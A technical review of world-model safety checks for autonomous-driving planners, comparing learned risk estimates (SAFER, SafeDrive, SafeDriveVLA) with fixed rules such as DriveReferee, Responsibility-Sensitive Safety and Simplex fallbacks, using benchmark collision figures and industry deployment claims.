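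UNISafe partly addresses this problem. If the planner's action fails the check, the filter tries the fallback action, and if the networks disagree too much about that as well, the robot halts and requests human help. In the Jenga task, the filter kept working when a block changed colour and halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training images. A robot arm can usually halt without harm. Braking was also safe in the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, where the ball touched nothing after it braked in all 2,500 cases they checked, but nothing else moves in that maze.

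The right response depends on why the forecast is doubtful. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the car can slow down and leave more room. If a van blocks the view, creeping forward may be best because it reveals what is behind the van, but creeping into floodwater could strand the car. For a left turn with a blocked view, Ma and colleagues list adjusting the timing, creeping, waiting and abandoning the turn as options, each only where feasible.

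Sometimes stopping is the most dangerous choice. Suppose fog on a motorway makes the forecast unreliable and the car stops in its lane. A driver behind, travelling at 100 km/h, first sees it from 60 m away, reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s². That driver hits the stationary car at about 64 km/h. Slowing gradually and pulling onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car would have to drive for several more seconds using either the unreliable forecast or a simpler one.

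## Does planning with imagined risk reduce crashes in driving tests?

Planning with imagined risk can reduce crashes in simulation. The clearest evidence comes from *SAFER*, whose planner hit 38% fewer pedestrians when it penalized plans for their estimated collision risk. Papers on several other systems also report fewer crashes, but much of the improvement comes from better training or from components that don't use imagined futures.

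### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same planner in a closed loop, with and without the check. Scoring single plans can't measure what happens after the check makes the car brake, when traffic has moved and the planner has to decide again. *A Latent-Centric Perspective on World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, Dong and Shao, 2026) proposes the Closed-loop Safety Gap as a measure of the mismatch between accurate prediction and safe driving.

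The results should include crash counts, because a composite score can be the same with or without a crash. The CARLA driving score multiplies the completed share of a route by 0.60 for each vehicle hit and 0.50 for each pedestrian hit. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 0.50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. The results should also report needless stops, since a car can avoid most crashes by hardly moving.

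Crashes are rare enough that small tests provide little evidence of whether a safety check reduces them. Suppose a planner crashes in 10% of drives and a check halves that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 430 independent drives with the check and 430 without it. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, about half the number needed for each group.

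Learned world models should also be compared with a simple predictor. In Qu and colleagues' highway simulations, a predictor that assumed constant speed and heading prevented almost as many crashes as the learned world model.

### Learning from staged failures

SAFER learns from drivers that make mistakes. In CARLA, an expert program drove for 278 hours. Thirteen weaker versions of a similar program, saved at different stages of its training, drove for about as long with random noise added to their controls. The expert then drove for another 56 hours with noise and scripted mistakes. Some of these mistakes delayed its braking by 0.5–1 s, but only when the car could still stop after the delay. Others delayed its start at a green light by 3–8 s.

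The recordings contain 30,566 collisions. The weaker drivers crashed about every 35 seconds, and even the undisturbed expert crashed about every ten minutes. Whichever driver was in control, the system recorded what the expert would have done and the expert's estimate of how well it would do from there, so the data show both the outcome of a mistake and a better action.

The world model compresses each scene into 256 numbers and predicts the next 16 states, or 1.6 s, in a single pass. Its risk head estimates the probability that a collision has happened by each of those steps. Ten times a second, the planner scores 135 candidates, centres a new search on the best 16 and scores another 135. Both rounds together take 22 ms. A candidate's score is

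predicted return − 50 × average over k of P(collision by step k)

where the return rewards good driving over the 1.6 s and adds an estimate of how well the drive would continue. A collision that the model predicts with certainty from the first step costs 50 points, about as much as a good plan earns. A certain collision at 0.8 s costs 28 points, and one at 1.6 s costs only 3. The predicted return also falls after a crash, so the full loss is larger, but no level of risk rules a plan out.

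The car follows a weighted average of the 16 best candidate plans rather than any one of them, and *SAFER* acknowledges that this average can score lower than the best candidate. If some good plans pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average could lead into it, so a veto would have to check the averaged plan.

### The same planner with and without the risk estimate

The researchers tested each version of SAFER on 76 routes, three times each, for a total of 228 drives.

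| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Drives that ended stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.9% |
| Plans without the risk estimate | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% |
| Plans with the risk estimate | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% |
| Also learns from its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% |
| Also retrains on more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% |

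The second and third versions use the same world model and search, so comparing them shows the effect of the risk estimate. The risk estimate raised the driving score by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13). The share of drives that finished without any collision rose from 38% to 50%. Vehicle collisions fell by about 3 per 100 km, which is less than the variation between runs.

The car also got stuck slightly less often with the risk estimate, so it didn't avoid pedestrians simply by staying still. But a drive counts as stuck only after 90 s, so the table doesn't show brief, needless braking. From one step to the next, the acceleration command changed just as much with the risk estimate as without it, and about six times as much as when the car only imitated the expert.

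Planning with the world model alone didn't reduce crashes. Without the risk estimate, the planner hit slightly more vehicles and pedestrians than plain imitation did, and it ran 5.7 red lights per 100 km, compared with 1.3 for imitation. But it completed more of each route, so it would have scored better on a test that measured only progress.

The last two versions improve mainly through further training. SAFER first drove for another 28 simulated hours, then used the results to update its predictions, reward estimates and risk head. Collisions of both kinds fell, but the driving score didn't improve in the two towns that weren't in the training data. When the researchers updated only the predictions of future states, pedestrian collisions didn't fall.

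They then added 6.5 million steps of driving, including encounters with pedestrians scripted to step into the road, and retrained the whole system. Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third, but the car got stuck more often. Overall, the driving score rose by 0.03, which could be due to chance.

All these versions took as input a bird's-eye view drawn from the simulator's own records, which gave the exact position and recent motion of every road user in a square 38 m wide. No real car has this information. The view would include, for example, a pedestrian hidden from the cameras by a parked van. The ablation therefore tests whether the risk estimate helps when the system is already given the position of every road user nearby.

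### Crashes the model foresees and crashes it misses

*SAFER* also tests the risk head on recorded driving, with 450 collisions and 150 crash-free stretches of 3 s each. A third of the collisions are with vehicles, a third are with pedestrians and the rest are of other kinds. The model receives the preceding 1.6 s of the recording and the actions the driver took next.

The head predicted a collision probability above 50% for at least 92% of the collisions from 1.4 s before impact onwards. A car at 50 km/h needs close to that much warning, 1.5 s. The head raised no false alarms on the crash-free stretches.

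The recordings came from the training data, so these results don't show how well the head recognises new dangers. The crash-free stretches total only seven and a half minutes, so although they contained no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as one every two and a half minutes, at 95% confidence.

The head was less accurate about timing. When the impact was 1.6 s away, it predicted the collision by the right moment in only 56% of cases, and it often placed the collision too late. SAFER penalizes later collisions less, so this error lowers the penalty for a dangerous plan.

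In its 228 drives, the final system still collided 68 times while moving: 47 times with vehicles, 20 times with pedestrians and once with a fixed object. In the last 1.6 s before impact, the risk head gave SAFER's own plan a collision probability above 50% in only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian collisions. A veto that used the same head and a 50% limit could have caught only those crashes, about three of the 67 with vehicles or pedestrians.

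Some of this is a selection effect. The planner avoids most plans that the head rates as dangerous, so the remaining crashes are mostly ones the head fails to predict. A stricter limit would help only partly. In 300 crash-free stretches from the same drives, the predicted probability never reached 4%, so a 4% limit would have raised no false alarms there. But the median probability before the crashes stayed below 2% until impact, so at any moment that limit would still miss more than half of the crashes.

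The head did influence the planner in other situations. At 315 moments, it assigned a collision probability above 50% to the plan that imitation alone would have followed. SAFER almost always switched to a plan that the head rated as safe, and in 92% of these cases no collision followed within 3 s. We don't know how many of the rejected plans would have ended in a crash.

### The same failures without a live check

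Training with a world model can also make driving safer. DreamerV3, a general reinforcement-learning method, trains a driving policy on imagined rollouts. The trained policy acts directly, without comparing the outcomes of candidate plans. The SAFER researchers trained DreamerV3 on their own recordings, including the added pedestrian data.

On the CARLA routes, DreamerV3 had a driving score of 0.82 and SAFER had 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. DreamerV3 hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km, compared with 5.5 for SAFER. Vehicle collisions and the share of drives that ended stuck were about equal. DreamerV3 did this without the extra 28 hours of its own driving, so the staged failures may matter more than checking each plan on the road.

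The comparison gave a different result in MetaDrive. That test replays 100 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, then repeats them with an opponent that steers towards a likely collision.

| Share of scenes with a crash | Recorded traffic | With the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 18.6% | 31.4% |
| DreamerV3 | 19.4% | 44.3% |
| CurricuVLM | 16.0% | 25.1% |

SAFER crashed much less often than DreamerV3 against the opponents, but the live check may not be the reason, because SAFER had also trained in the simulator for another million steps, alternating between recorded traffic and such opponents. CurricuVLM, which trains a driver on dangerous scenes generated for it, crashed least of the three. SAFER had the highest average reward of every method tested, with and without the opponent, so a team that looked only at reward would have picked a system that crashed more often than CurricuVLM.

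Other training methods add no safety check to the finished car. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used rewards that penalise collisions to fine-tune a planner built on a latent world model. The reported collision rate on nuScenes recordings fell from 0.30% to 0.05%.

In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected paths that stay within a metre of the expert's on average but still score zero on NAVSIM, for example because they clip another car. Training pushes the model's path away from these near copies. A temporary branch of the network, removed before the model drives, also learns to tell them from the expert's path. On the difficult navhard scenes, the model reached an EPDMS of 40.4, about 4% above the best similar model without a separate scorer. This is a gain in driving quality and doesn't show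 whether a veto would work.

### SafeDrive's 61 collisions

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, present a planner whose world model represents each road user separately instead of filling in a grid. It narrows 256 candidate trajectories to 128 and predicts how the surrounding road users would move in response to each one. For each road user i and each half-second step h, it then estimates the probability p of avoiding contact, and multiplies the results:

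P(no collision) = Πᵢ Πₕ pᵢ,ₕ

In NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, the paths chosen by the full system led to 61 collisions, or 0.5%. The no-collision score was 99.5 with the full system and 99.0 without the world model, so the imagined futures and the checks on them removed roughly half of the collisions. Two other forms of the check helped less. The score was 99.2 when the world model was used with only a single safety score for the whole scene, and 99.3 with a hard filter that discarded every candidate path overlapping a road user's predicted path.

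The product works for ranking plans but would be a poor basis for rejecting them. With ten road users and eight steps, it has 80 factors, and if each is 0.99, the product is only 45%, which implies a 55% risk. The true risk may be far lower because the estimates for neighbouring steps overlap heavily. The plans may still be ranked correctly, since all candidates in a scene face the same road users. But a fixed limit would reject far more plans on a busy street than on an empty one.

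The 61 collisions were with replayed road users. Real drivers might have avoided some of them, but might also have responded badly to plans counted as safe in the replay. In one failure that the paper shows, the car hits a pedestrian stepping out of a stopped vehicle. The door had already begun to open, but the model didn't treat this as a warning.

SafeDrive also ran in a closed loop on Bench2Drive, where it successfully completed 42.4% of routes, compared with 31.4% for WoTE. Its ablations all use NAVSIM, so we can't tell how much of this difference comes from the collision check.

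*SafeDrive*'s choice of baselines makes its result on the Bench2Drive benchmark look stronger than it is. SafeDrive has a driving score of 66.8, and the best rival in the paper's comparison has 63.5. SimLingo, a 2025 planner that the paper cites but leaves out of that comparison, scores about 85. SimLingo learned from a different expert driver, which may explain much of its lead over SafeDrive.

### Imagining an unsafe instruction

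A car that accepts spoken instructions can be told to do something dangerous, such as keep its speed when something is blocking the lane. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict what would happen during 2.5 s of strict compliance. The driving network receives that prediction along with the camera image, then decides whether to obey at once, obey cautiously or override the instruction.

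SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions on 150 simulated routes with unsafe instructions, compared with 60 for the best version of SimLingo.

| System | Collisions | Safe instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, safest version | 60 | 56% |
| New driving network alone | 46 | 55% |
| With the explicit choice to obey or override | 40 | 60% |
| With the imagined future as well | 38 | 83% |

The imagined future accounts for only two of the 22 avoided collisions, a difference that could easily be chance. The driving score on the unsafe routes even fell slightly when the researchers added it. The main benefit was less needless caution. The car followed far more of the safe instructions, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the network identifying when compliance would be harmless.

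The forecasts were moderately informative about danger. A classifier that read the predicted scene two seconds ahead rated a clip with a coming hazard as more dangerous than a safe clip 74% of the time, compared with 65% when it read only the present scene and 79% when it read the real future scene. The system also makes the same forecast whatever speed the driver asks for, so it can't predict that 50 km/h would be safe and 80 km/h would not.

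### Two more ways to price risk

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe RaWMPC, which learns about danger without an expert. In a simulator, it deliberately tries some actions that its own model rates as dangerous and learns from what happens. When driving, it uses camera images and picks the candidate with the lowest cost:

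cost = Σₖ ηₖ × (−progressₖ + Σⱼ λⱼ·Eₖ,ⱼ), with ηₖ = max(2¹⁻ᵏ, 1/8)

E is the predicted probability of a violation of type j, such as hitting a pedestrian, at step k, and λ is its severity. The weight η halves at each step until it reaches one eighth, because later predictions are less certain. Progress in the first step therefore counts eight times as much as an equally large penalty in the fourth. Like SAFER's formula, this weighting gives the least weight to the crashes the car has the most time to avoid.

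Sun and colleagues report that RaWMPC outperforms earlier systems on Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, and that its advantage is larger in unfamiliar scenes. Higher composite scores alone don't show that the risk estimate prevented collisions.

Guo and Langari (2026), in *CorrRisk-WM*, estimate when another road user would first enter the space that a candidate trajectory needs. The model divides the trajectory into time slices and predicts a hazard h for each one, meaning the probability that the road user enters in that slice if it hasn't entered before. The probability of entry at any time is

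1 − Πₖ (1 − hₖ)

A hazard of 10% in each of four time slices gives a total risk of 34%. The chances of getting through each slice safely can be multiplied because each hazard is conditional on nothing having happened earlier. SafeDrive's probabilities are not conditional on this.

On 29,176 recorded Waymo scenes, CorrRisk-WM chose plans that collided in 4.88% of cases, the lowest rate among the methods compared. This rate isn't comparable with SafeDrive's 0.5%, because the recordings, candidate plans and rules for counting a collision all differ. Removing the part that predicts how the scene evolves lowered average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks dangerous cases above safe ones, from 0.86 to 0.76, which is good evidence that the predictions help to recognise risky plans. But the road users in this test follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, and Guo and Langari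 leave closed-loop crash tests to future work.

### How far simulated crashes resemble real ones

Replayed traffic distorts the closed-loop results as well. In MetaDrive, one baseline covered only about 6% of the road on average and still crashed in 23% of the recorded scenes, more often than SAFER. Some of those crashes were probably replayed vehicles running into a car in their way. During training in MetaDrive, the SAFER researchers switched off their rule that harder braking must not be rated as riskier, because slowing down there can cause a rear-end collision. A check that brakes early may therefore look worse in MetaDrive than it would among drivers who respond.

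Traffic in CARLA reacts in ways that programmers chose. A simulated pedestrian who steps out on a trigger doesn't glance hesitantly first, and a real one may stop halfway or run. SAFER's final system still collided about once every 4.5 km, so its results are useful for comparing versions of a planner but of little use for estimating how often such a car would crash in a real city.

Much of the direct evidence also comes from overlapping research teams. *SAFER* shares authors with the highway study by Qu and colleagues and with the crash-prediction study by Sheng and colleagues, which includes the trials with the pedestrian dummy.

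## Should the safety verdict be learned or computed by a fixed rule?

When SAFER's risk head rates a coming crash as unlikely, its output doesn't show whether the rollout left out the danger or the head misjudged it. The check combines perception, which estimates where the road and the other road users are and will be, with a verdict on whether the planned path runs into them. Perception has to be learned from sensor data because nobody can write a formula that turns camera pixels into the position of a van, but the verdict can be computed with plain geometry.

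Yu and colleagues tested this division in DriveReferee (September 2026). They argue that a car on the road already has the rule a benchmark uses to detect a collision, and lacks only the map to apply it to. WoTE and SAFER learn the verdict as well.

### Five points on a map

DriveReferee's planner is a world-action model, a network that generates a video of the future together with the car's path. The safety check relies on a separate network instead of the generated video. This network uses recent front-camera images to predict two kinds of map, with cells 0.4 m wide. One marks where the car may drive, and the other marks the space that vehicles occupy now and at each half second of the next four seconds.

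The check first simulates how the car would follow the planned path from its current speed. At each simulated position, it looks up five points on the maps: the car's four corners and its centre. The position is a violation if any point lies off the road or in a cell that a vehicle occupies. The check also records the clearance, which is the smallest distance from any point to an unsafe cell. It raises an alarm if

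violations > 0 or clearance ≤ 0.4 m

Suppose a plan brings one corner of the car to 0.3 m from the road edge. This triggers the alarm, and the planner draws a second path. The car takes the second path if it improves the clearance by at least 0.4 m, so it switches if that path keeps 0.9 m away but stays with the first if it keeps only 0.6 m away. The car also drives the first path when both leave the road for the same length of time, so DriveReferee ranks plans but never vetoes them.

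Both paths are judged on the same predicted maps, so an error in the maps often affects both and may still leave them ranked correctly. But the maps can't show another driver slowing down because the car has pulled out.

### The rule against learned verifiers

Yu and colleagues compared the fixed rule with learned verifiers on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes. Every method used the same planner, the same two candidate paths per scene and about the same number of extra samples. The rule raised the EPDMS by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42), and the best two learned verifiers raised it by 0.26 and 0.23. Choosing at random, or preferring the smoother or more conservative path, gained almost nothing. The rule's lead over the best learned verifiers is small, and Yu and colleagues claim only that no learned verifier was significantly better than the rule.

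Those verifiers worked from image features, so they had to learn perception and the verdict together. To isolate the verdict, Yu and colleagues trained another verifier on 66,385 paths labelled by the benchmark's evaluator and gave it the same predicted maps as the rule. Its score differed from the rule's by −0.01 points (−0.15 to 0.14), and the two chose the same path in 83% of scenes. The learned verifier gained no measurable advantage, although in principle it could have learned to correct for typical errors in the maps.

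With a larger sampling budget, the learned verifier gained less than the fixed rule at every amount of labels tested. It gained nothing with 5% of the labels, 0.33 points with half of them and 0.27 with all of them, while the rule gained 0.35 points without any labels.

NAVSIM, the benchmark for this comparison, uses geometry to determine collisions and road departures, so the learned verifiers were trained to imitate a rule very similar to the fixed one they were compared with. The results suggest that a network needn't learn a rule its developers already have, but they can't show whether a learned verdict would catch dangers that the rule leaves out.

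### What the rule missed

Yu and colleagues compared the rule's verdicts with the official evaluator's on 5,300 paths from 1,060 scenes in which the planner had failed. The verdicts often differed, even when the rule used true maps.

| Violation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | 0.995 | 0.631 |
| Collision | 0.931 | 0.792 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The recall figures mean that the rule missed 37% of road departures and 21% of collisions, even without perception errors. It agreed with the evaluator in 91.0% of cases overall, but a check that always output "safe" would have agreed in 73.5%.

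Some of these misses happen because the rule checks only five points on a coarse grid. A corner that is 0.2 m over the road edge can still fall in a cell marked as road. When a car 2 m wide drives straight ahead, its five points trace only three lines across the map, 1 m apart, and a narrow object can fit between two of them. Checking more points on a finer grid should reduce these misses.

A more serious gap is that the second map covers only vehicles, so a path that hits a pedestrian triggers no alarm unless it also leaves the road or comes close to a vehicle.

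Predicted maps add their own errors. Clearance to the road edge differed by an average of 0.50 m between the predicted and true maps, more than the 0.4 m alarm threshold. The paper gives no comparable figure for clearance to other vehicles.

When used during driving, the check prevented a collision or road departure in 53 scenes and caused one in 9 other scenes. This net gain of 44 scenes accounts for roughly all of the 0.30-point improvement. The check raised an alarm in about a third of all scenes. That is tolerable when an alarm only triggers a second sample, but a car that braked at every alarm would be almost unusable.

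The rule was more useful in training than as a run-time check. Yu and colleagues ran it on true maps to build 462 pairs of paths. Each pair had a safe path with the largest clearance and an unsafe path that closely resembled the human driver's. Training the planner to prefer the safe path raised its EPDMS by 0.92 points. Adding the run-time check to this planner then changed the score by −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04). Even with true maps, the check would have added only 0.08. The check might still help in situations that training didn't cover, but these results give little evidence of that.

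### A safe distance from a formula

Fixed rules for automated driving are much older than DriveReferee. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but the car may still be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

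RSS formalises five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum gap to the car in front is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. Afterwards it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

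Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values of 1 s for ρ, 3.5 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. With both cars at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, this gives

d = 13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 ≈ 41 m

Most of this distance allows for the rear car's weaker braking and for the possibility that it was speeding up. If we assume it was not speeding up, d falls to 26 m, close to the 25 m that German drivers customarily leave at this speed.

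Once the gap has dropped below d and the response time is over, the rear car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision resembles the argument for safety filters. The gap must become unsafe before a crash can happen, and at that moment the required braking is still enough to prevent one. Most planners have no such proof, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that published work mostly reports benchmark improvements rather than formal guarantees.

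RSS also has no survivorship bias, because it assumes the front car will brake as hard as B allows, even if the car has never braked hard in any recording, rather than predicting what it will probably do. In slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, RSS checks whether an AI planner's proposed action is safe.

Choosing B involves a compromise, however. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with an unlimited B, the rule would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that raises the gap to 53 m, which is too long for dense city traffic. They want regulators to help set such values.

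The formula also needs correct measurements, because using the dry-road following gap on ice would be dangerous and using the gap needed on ice everywhere would be impractical. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated a gap of more than half a kilometre for a car on ice following one on a good surface, both at 90 km/h.

They also found a case that the formula doesn't cover. The formula compares where the two cars stop, and the original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², both from 50 km/h, with a response time of 1 s and no acceleration. The formula requires a gap of only 1.8 m. But the cars get 4 m closer before their speeds match, so they collide, even though the formula puts the rear car's stopping point behind the front car's. Koopman and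 colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases. A fixed rule can be wrong too, but people can find the error by working through its assumptions.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor lets the complex controller run while the situation is safe and otherwise switches to the simple one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls.

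Lui Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

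A driving command is harder to check, since there may be no way to prove it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight software is meant to stay within the limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

Isolating the safe controller from the neural network also matters. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the two in separate virtual machines on one chip, so the safe controller can take over even if the network crashes, responds too late or comes under attack. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, not on a road vehicle.

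The hardest part is deciding when to switch. One approach is to base the decision on the car's stopping time. The rule-based verifier in *AutoAgent0* blocks a plan that would hit a vehicle or fixed object within 1.5 s or a pedestrian within 3 s. It extends either limit to the stopping time plus half a second if that is longer. At 50 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², both limits become about 4 s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes setting such thresholds using failures found in testing.

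The simple controller can also have more than one level. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) combines two RSS-based fallbacks, one that still pursues a driving goal and one that only avoids collisions. This design could suit a motorway, where stopping in the lane may be the most dangerous response.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to a real car. Fixed rules checked whether each path from a learned planner exceeded physical limits, broke traffic rules or overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users. If the path failed, the car took the most similar path that passed, from a set that included emergency stops.

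| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

These gains are far larger than DriveReferee's, probably because the planner was much worse. On its own, it had a collision about every 11 miles, so there were many obvious mistakes for the rules to catch. One common mistake was treating a bus as car-sized. DriveReferee's planner, by contrast, already avoided at-fault collisions in more than 99% of scenes.

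Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers. The fallback controlled the car for 7.9% of the driving time. That distance is too short to measure a crash rate, and in simulation the car with the rules still had a collision about every 217 miles. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The rules hadn't allowed enough for errors in predicting that vehicle's motion.

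### A ball rolling into the road

If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, a geometric check may find that the vehicle's path misses the ball and approve it. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after the ball. The check can calculate the distances correctly and still miss this danger, because it has no rule linking a ball to a child.

The best argument for learning the verdict is that a learned verifier can use clues that a map leaves out, such as a brake light or an opening car door. *DriveVer* (2026) presents a verifier that takes camera images, the car's motion and a proposed path, and returns a safety score and a corrected path in 80 ms. DriveReferee's geometric check can't suggest a correction, so any better path has to come from the planner.

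A network learns that a child may follow a ball into the road only if its training data show this pattern. DriveVer's training examples build on NAVSIM, where a ball affects the score only if a collision or another scored event follows. Because the labels describe geometric outcomes in replayed traffic, they do little to train a verifier to be cautious when no such event follows.

People can instead write more rules. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, did this for emergency vehicles that run red lights. Their rules take away the car's right of way when an emergency vehicle is within 20 m of the junction or due to enter it within 10 s. If the learned planner's path then looks too risky, a conventional planner takes over. In the CARLA simulator, this reduced collisions by 89%. But the system got some information directly from the simulator,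 including which vehicles were emergency vehicles, and the researchers wrote the right-of-way rules for the kind of situation they tested. The result shows that a rule can work well for an anticipated hazard.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found a similar trade-off. Explicit rules can give strong guarantees, but only if their criteria and inputs describe the task correctly. Learned verifiers cover more tasks, but their verdicts depend on how well they generalise beyond their training data.

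### Adding caution without overriding the rule

A car can use both methods. Every plan must pass the fixed rule, and the world model can reject further plans but can't approve one that the rule has rejected. This reduces the harm from survivorship bias, because if the world model wrongly predicts a safe ending to a dangerous plan, the car still has whatever protection the rule provides.

A fixed rule causes more needless caution. If the rule treats a drifting plastic bag as a solid obstacle, the car brakes even when the world model correctly predicts that the bag is harmless. The world model's own false alarms add to this. SafetyNet's rules alone increased passive driving by 29.5%.

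The arrangement also fails if the rule depends on the world model's forecast, because a pedestrian who vanishes from the forecast also vanishes from the rule's map. A more independent rule would use road users' measured positions and assume their worst reasonable behaviour, as RSS does.

Some combined systems use the fixed rule only during training. CoPhy, the planner in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, predicts a separate set of future maps for each candidate path. During training, a fixed formula rewards paths that avoid obstacles and stay on the road in those maps. When driving, CoPhy chooses a path using learned scores, based partly on how closely the path resembles human driving, and no collision rule can block that choice. The neuro-symbolic world model described earlier also used explicit rules to improve what it learned.

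Koopman and colleagues propose a different combination, in which the car selects a rule based on its estimate of the situation. They divide driving conditions into small regions, such as dry roads or streets with children nearby, and calculate safe behaviour separately for each. If the car detects a ball in the road, it sharply raises its estimate of the chance that a child will follow and switches to a region with a very low speed limit. The proof for each region stays simple, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region.

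A world model could help make that choice, but its errors are much more dangerous in one direction than the other. A false prediction that a child will appear delays the car by a few seconds, whereas misclassifying an icy road as dry can make the RSS gap at 90 km/h hundreds of metres too short. A cautious design would let the model's forecast tighten the rule immediately, but require separate evidence, such as a measurement of the tyres' grip, before relaxing it.

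## What would it take to rely on such a veto on public roads?

To rely on a world-model veto on public roads, a company would have to show that the veto almost never brakes without cause in thousands of hours of driving, and that it catches nearly all of a large number of real dangers. None of the company statements below gives either rate for a check inside a moving car. Most describe world models as tools for training and testing driving software before it reaches the road.

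### What runs in the car

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the US, introduced its World Model in February 2026 as a simulator and does not use it to approve actions on the road. The model builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments, and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other road users. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for example to check whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. Waymo says its software has driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation.

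Like Waymo, comma.ai uses its current world model as a simulator. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company uses this simulator to train the driving software it ships to customers. During training, the world model also receives images from a later moment in the recorded drive, which help it work out how the car should recover from a simulated mistake. A car on the road has no images from the future, so this version couldn't serve as a live check.

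Baidu, which runs robotaxis in 28 cities, calls its Apollo World model an "examiner" that tests driving software in simulation, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). NVIDIA and Wayve likewise present their Cosmos and GAIA models mainly as sources of synthetic driving data and test scenes.

The Chinese carmaker NIO comes closest to claiming a live check. NIO (2024) said that its world model could simulate 216 scenarios in 100 ms to find the best decision. A car at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 m in that time. China Daily's *World models new driver for auto autonomy* reports that the first version has been in cars since May 2025 and picks a path by filtering the scenarios. Both accounts describe ranking, but neither mentions a threshold for rejecting all 216.

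It is also unclear how much of NIO's model runs in the car. According to ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO’s World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025), the foundation version is for training, and NIO can distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it. China Daily describes a similar division at Huawei, between a "world engine" in the cloud that generates training scenes and a separate model in the vehicle that makes the decisions. An engineer quoted in KrASIA's *What exactly is a “world model” in smart driving?* expects a better cloud model to train a better model for the car. That is plausible, but testing the cloud model doesn't measure the errors of the model in the car.

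NIO has begun sending a new release of its system to more than 700,000 cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nio rolls out NWM assisted-driving update to more than 700,000 cars*. After an earlier release in January 2026, the distance customers drove with city assistance switched on rose by 92%, according to company figures reported by news18a. This increase suggests that customers like the system, but it doesn't measure missed hazards or false alarms. Because the system only assists the driver, a human remains responsible for catching what it misses.

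### Fourteen false alarms an hour

A false alarm rate that looks low in a test can make a car undrivable. A car that checks its plan every 2.5 s makes 1,440 checks an hour. Sheng and colleagues measured false alarm rates of up to about 1% on routine nuScenes clips. At that rate, the car would brake needlessly about 14 times an hour.

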